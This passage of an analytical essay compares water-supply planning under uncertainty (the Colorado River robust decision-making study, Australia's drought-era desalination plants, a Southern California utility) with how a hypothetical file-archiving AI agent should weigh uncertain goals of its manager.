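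The analogy fails because each state already knows what it wants, and giving water to one state takes it from another. G1, G2 and G3 are guesses about what a single manager wants, and the manager can resolve the conflict between them by answering a question. The river is a better comparison for a dispute between the manager and the records office, where both goals are real and more evidence won't eliminate either.

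### Desalination in Australia

Several of Australia's largest cities ordered desalination plants during the Millennium drought, which historians date to 2001–09. Accounts of the orders describe an emergency response and don't mention RDM or info-gap analysis. The reasoning looks more like plain worst-case planning, in which a government prepares for the drought to continue and gives little weight to the chance of rain.

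Fluence's *Sydney’s giant desalination plant may be more a burden than a boon*, a blog post by a water technology company, says that Sydney's main dam dropped to 34% of its capacity during the drought. The rain returned just as the city's desalination plant began operating, and within two years the dam was full and the plant was on standby. Queensland spent A$1.2 billion on a desalination plant and A$2.6 billion on a scheme to purify and reuse sewage. According to Circle of Blue's *Australian State Considers Selling Its Biggest Water Assets, Built During Drought Panic*, both were out of use a few years later but still cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

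The largest bill was in Victoria, where Melbourne's plant began operating in 2012. MacroBusiness' *Desalination plants pump endless stupidity* (2014), a blog post hostile to the plants, quotes a press report that Victorians will have paid more than A$18 billion by 2039–40 even if they never take any water. The same report puts the combined cost of building the plants in Victoria, New South Wales, Adelaide and the Gold Coast at more than A$10 billion.

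#### What idleness costs

Nearly all of the reported cost of keeping Sydney's desalination plant on standby seems to be the cost of building it. Fluence puts the standby cost at more than A$195 million a year. Eco-Business' *Sydney desalination plant to be switched off* quotes an official who said the payments were A$16 million a month and covered the cost of building the plant and its pipeline. That comes to A$192 million a year. The government committed itself to those payments when it ordered the plant, and could not avoid them by switching it on or off.

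Running the plant cost much less than building it. The Greens, a party that opposed the plant, estimated that households had spent A$80 million on running it over two years, and complained that most of the water had since flowed over the dam's spillway. The important decisions were therefore whether to build the plant, how large to make it and when to build it.

John Kaye, a Greens politician, argued that if the city needed a plant for some future drought, it should build one in the future. That makes sense if a city can finish a plant before its dams run dry. With the main dam at 34% and no sign of the drought ending, waiting was clearly risky. A city could reduce that risk by getting the site, permits and design ready without starting construction.

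#### Waste or insurance?

The dry weather returned. In August 2018, Sydney's storage fell close to the 60% level at which the plant would restart, and by 2019 the city's plan for future droughts was to double the plant's output. Melbourne's storage was below 55% in March 2019, its lowest level since 2011, and the Victorian government placed the largest order so far with the city's plant.

Taylor, Western and Langford (2019), in *Why we need to use water desalination plants early*, supported that order. Their modelling of Melbourne's supply suggested that running the plant early is expensive at first but saves money in the long run by helping the city avoid an emergency. This supports using a plant that already exists, but doesn't show that Victoria should have built one of that size.

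The Australian Water Association's *Do desalination plants make economic sense* calls desalination a form of insurance and says that earlier investments are now paying off in many cities. The association represents the water industry, so it has an interest in that conclusion. But it also correctly frames the dispute as a question of how much insurance is worth buying.

Whether the plant is worth its price depends on how often it prevents a severe water shortage and how much damage each shortage would do. Ignoring interest, A$18 billion spread evenly over 28 years is about A$640 million a year. Suppose a severe shortage in Melbourne would cost A$20 billion, a figure chosen only for illustration. The plant would then be worth its price if it prevented one about every 31 years. If the damage were half that, it would have to prevent one about every 16 years. A single year, whether wet like 2010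 or dry like 2019, is too little evidence to judge the plant by.

Critics have a stronger argument when they compare the plants with alternatives. *The yuck factor pushes a premier towards desalination yet again*, by historians at the University of Western Australia, says that desalination has reassured people in times of crisis but has not always proved its value. It argues that cities should reconsider recycled water, which bitterly divided voters in Toowoomba in 2006. But recycling would not have solved the problem of idle capacity. Queensland's recycling scheme also went unused, and it cost more than twice as much as the state's desalination plant.

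Kalra and colleagues name two mistakes a planner can make. Under-adaptation means leaving people exposed to possible conditions the planner ignored, and over-adaptation means paying for protection that turns out to be unnecessary. They also warn that protection can change behaviour. A new dike may encourage people to build homes behind it, which puts more of them at risk if the sea rises higher than expected.

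If the Australian plant orders were a mistake, the most likely fault was in the set of futures the planners considered. A worst-case planner ignores what a plan costs in a wet decade, and so rates a very large plant and a modest one equally as long as both get the city through the drought. Under minimax regret, the money spent on unused capacity would at least have counted against the larger plant.

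An archive agent could make the same mistake after the manager is upset to find one original missing. It might plan only for G3 and buy enough storage to copy everything for years, when a small spare drive would protect the few files that matter. The agent should judge the purchase by how probable G3 was and what the drive cost, not by whether she ever asks for a letter back. It should also watch for the effect seen with the dike, since the manager may take less care with her files once she knows that copies exist.

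The comparison with insurance partly fails because the manager's goal doesn't change. An idle plant can still pay for itself, since another drought will come eventually, but if the manager's goal is G1, the protection against G3 will never be useful to her. The comparison works better for a company that installs the same agent in thousands of offices, since some of those managers will care about their letters.

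### What the methods ask of an agency

An agency that wants to use RDM or a similar method needs time, money, expertise and the authority to act on the result. Kalra and colleagues, who include RDM's co-developer Robert Lempert, say a growing set of case studies shows that the methods can work in practice without being more expensive or complicated than traditional planning.

The Colorado study was costly and complex, and it needed a federal agency, seven states, RAND and two engineering consultancies. The analysts ran more than 20,000 simulations without new measures and as many again for each of the four portfolios, over 100,000 in total. Even then, their model was too coarse to assess local water deliveries or effects on wildlife properly, and some participants disagreed with the ratings of the options. The case shows that a small agency could not copy the whole exercise, but it doesn't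 refute Kalra and colleagues, because a traditional study of a river shared by seven states would also have been a large project.

An agency can build expertise in these methods with practice. In 2012 the bureau was only beginning to explore them and relied on outside help. By 2026 the bureau was using them as the framework for its own legally required analysis of the river's future. That is a success for the methods, even though the analysis did not bring the states together.

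Many of the proposals the bureau received in 2012 concerned how to govern the river and share its water. The study recorded these proposals but did not assess them, because they raised serious legal and policy questions. It also carried a disclaimer that nobody could use it against a state in legal proceedings as evidence of what the river's laws mean. These limits probably made it easier for the states to take part, but they also left unanalyzed the subject on which the states disagreed most.

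The Inland Empire Utilities Agency in Southern California is a clearer success. It revised its water plan because of an RDM study, whereas the 2012 study on the Colorado did not change a real decision. The agency controlled most of the measures it was considering, such as recycling and groundwater storage, and could adopt a new plan without the consent of seven governments. A few years of rainfall cannot show whether the revised plan will turn out better than the old one.

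An archive agent is more like the Inland Empire agency than the Colorado states because it can carry out its own choice at once. This avoids the delay that weakened the Colorado study, but it also removes the chance to object beforehand, which Arizona had because it could go to court before the new rules took effect. The manager may not learn of a deletion until the file is gone, so the designer has to decide which choices the agent may make alone.

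None of these cases can show whether people choose better with a formal method, because nobody made the same decision without one. To find out, researchers would have to give two groups the same problem, show the stress tests to only one, and score both groups' choices over futures that neither had examined. A designer can run a trial like this far more easily than a water agency can, by creating thousands of simulated managers, hiding each one's true goal from the agent, and comparing the results of different decision rules.
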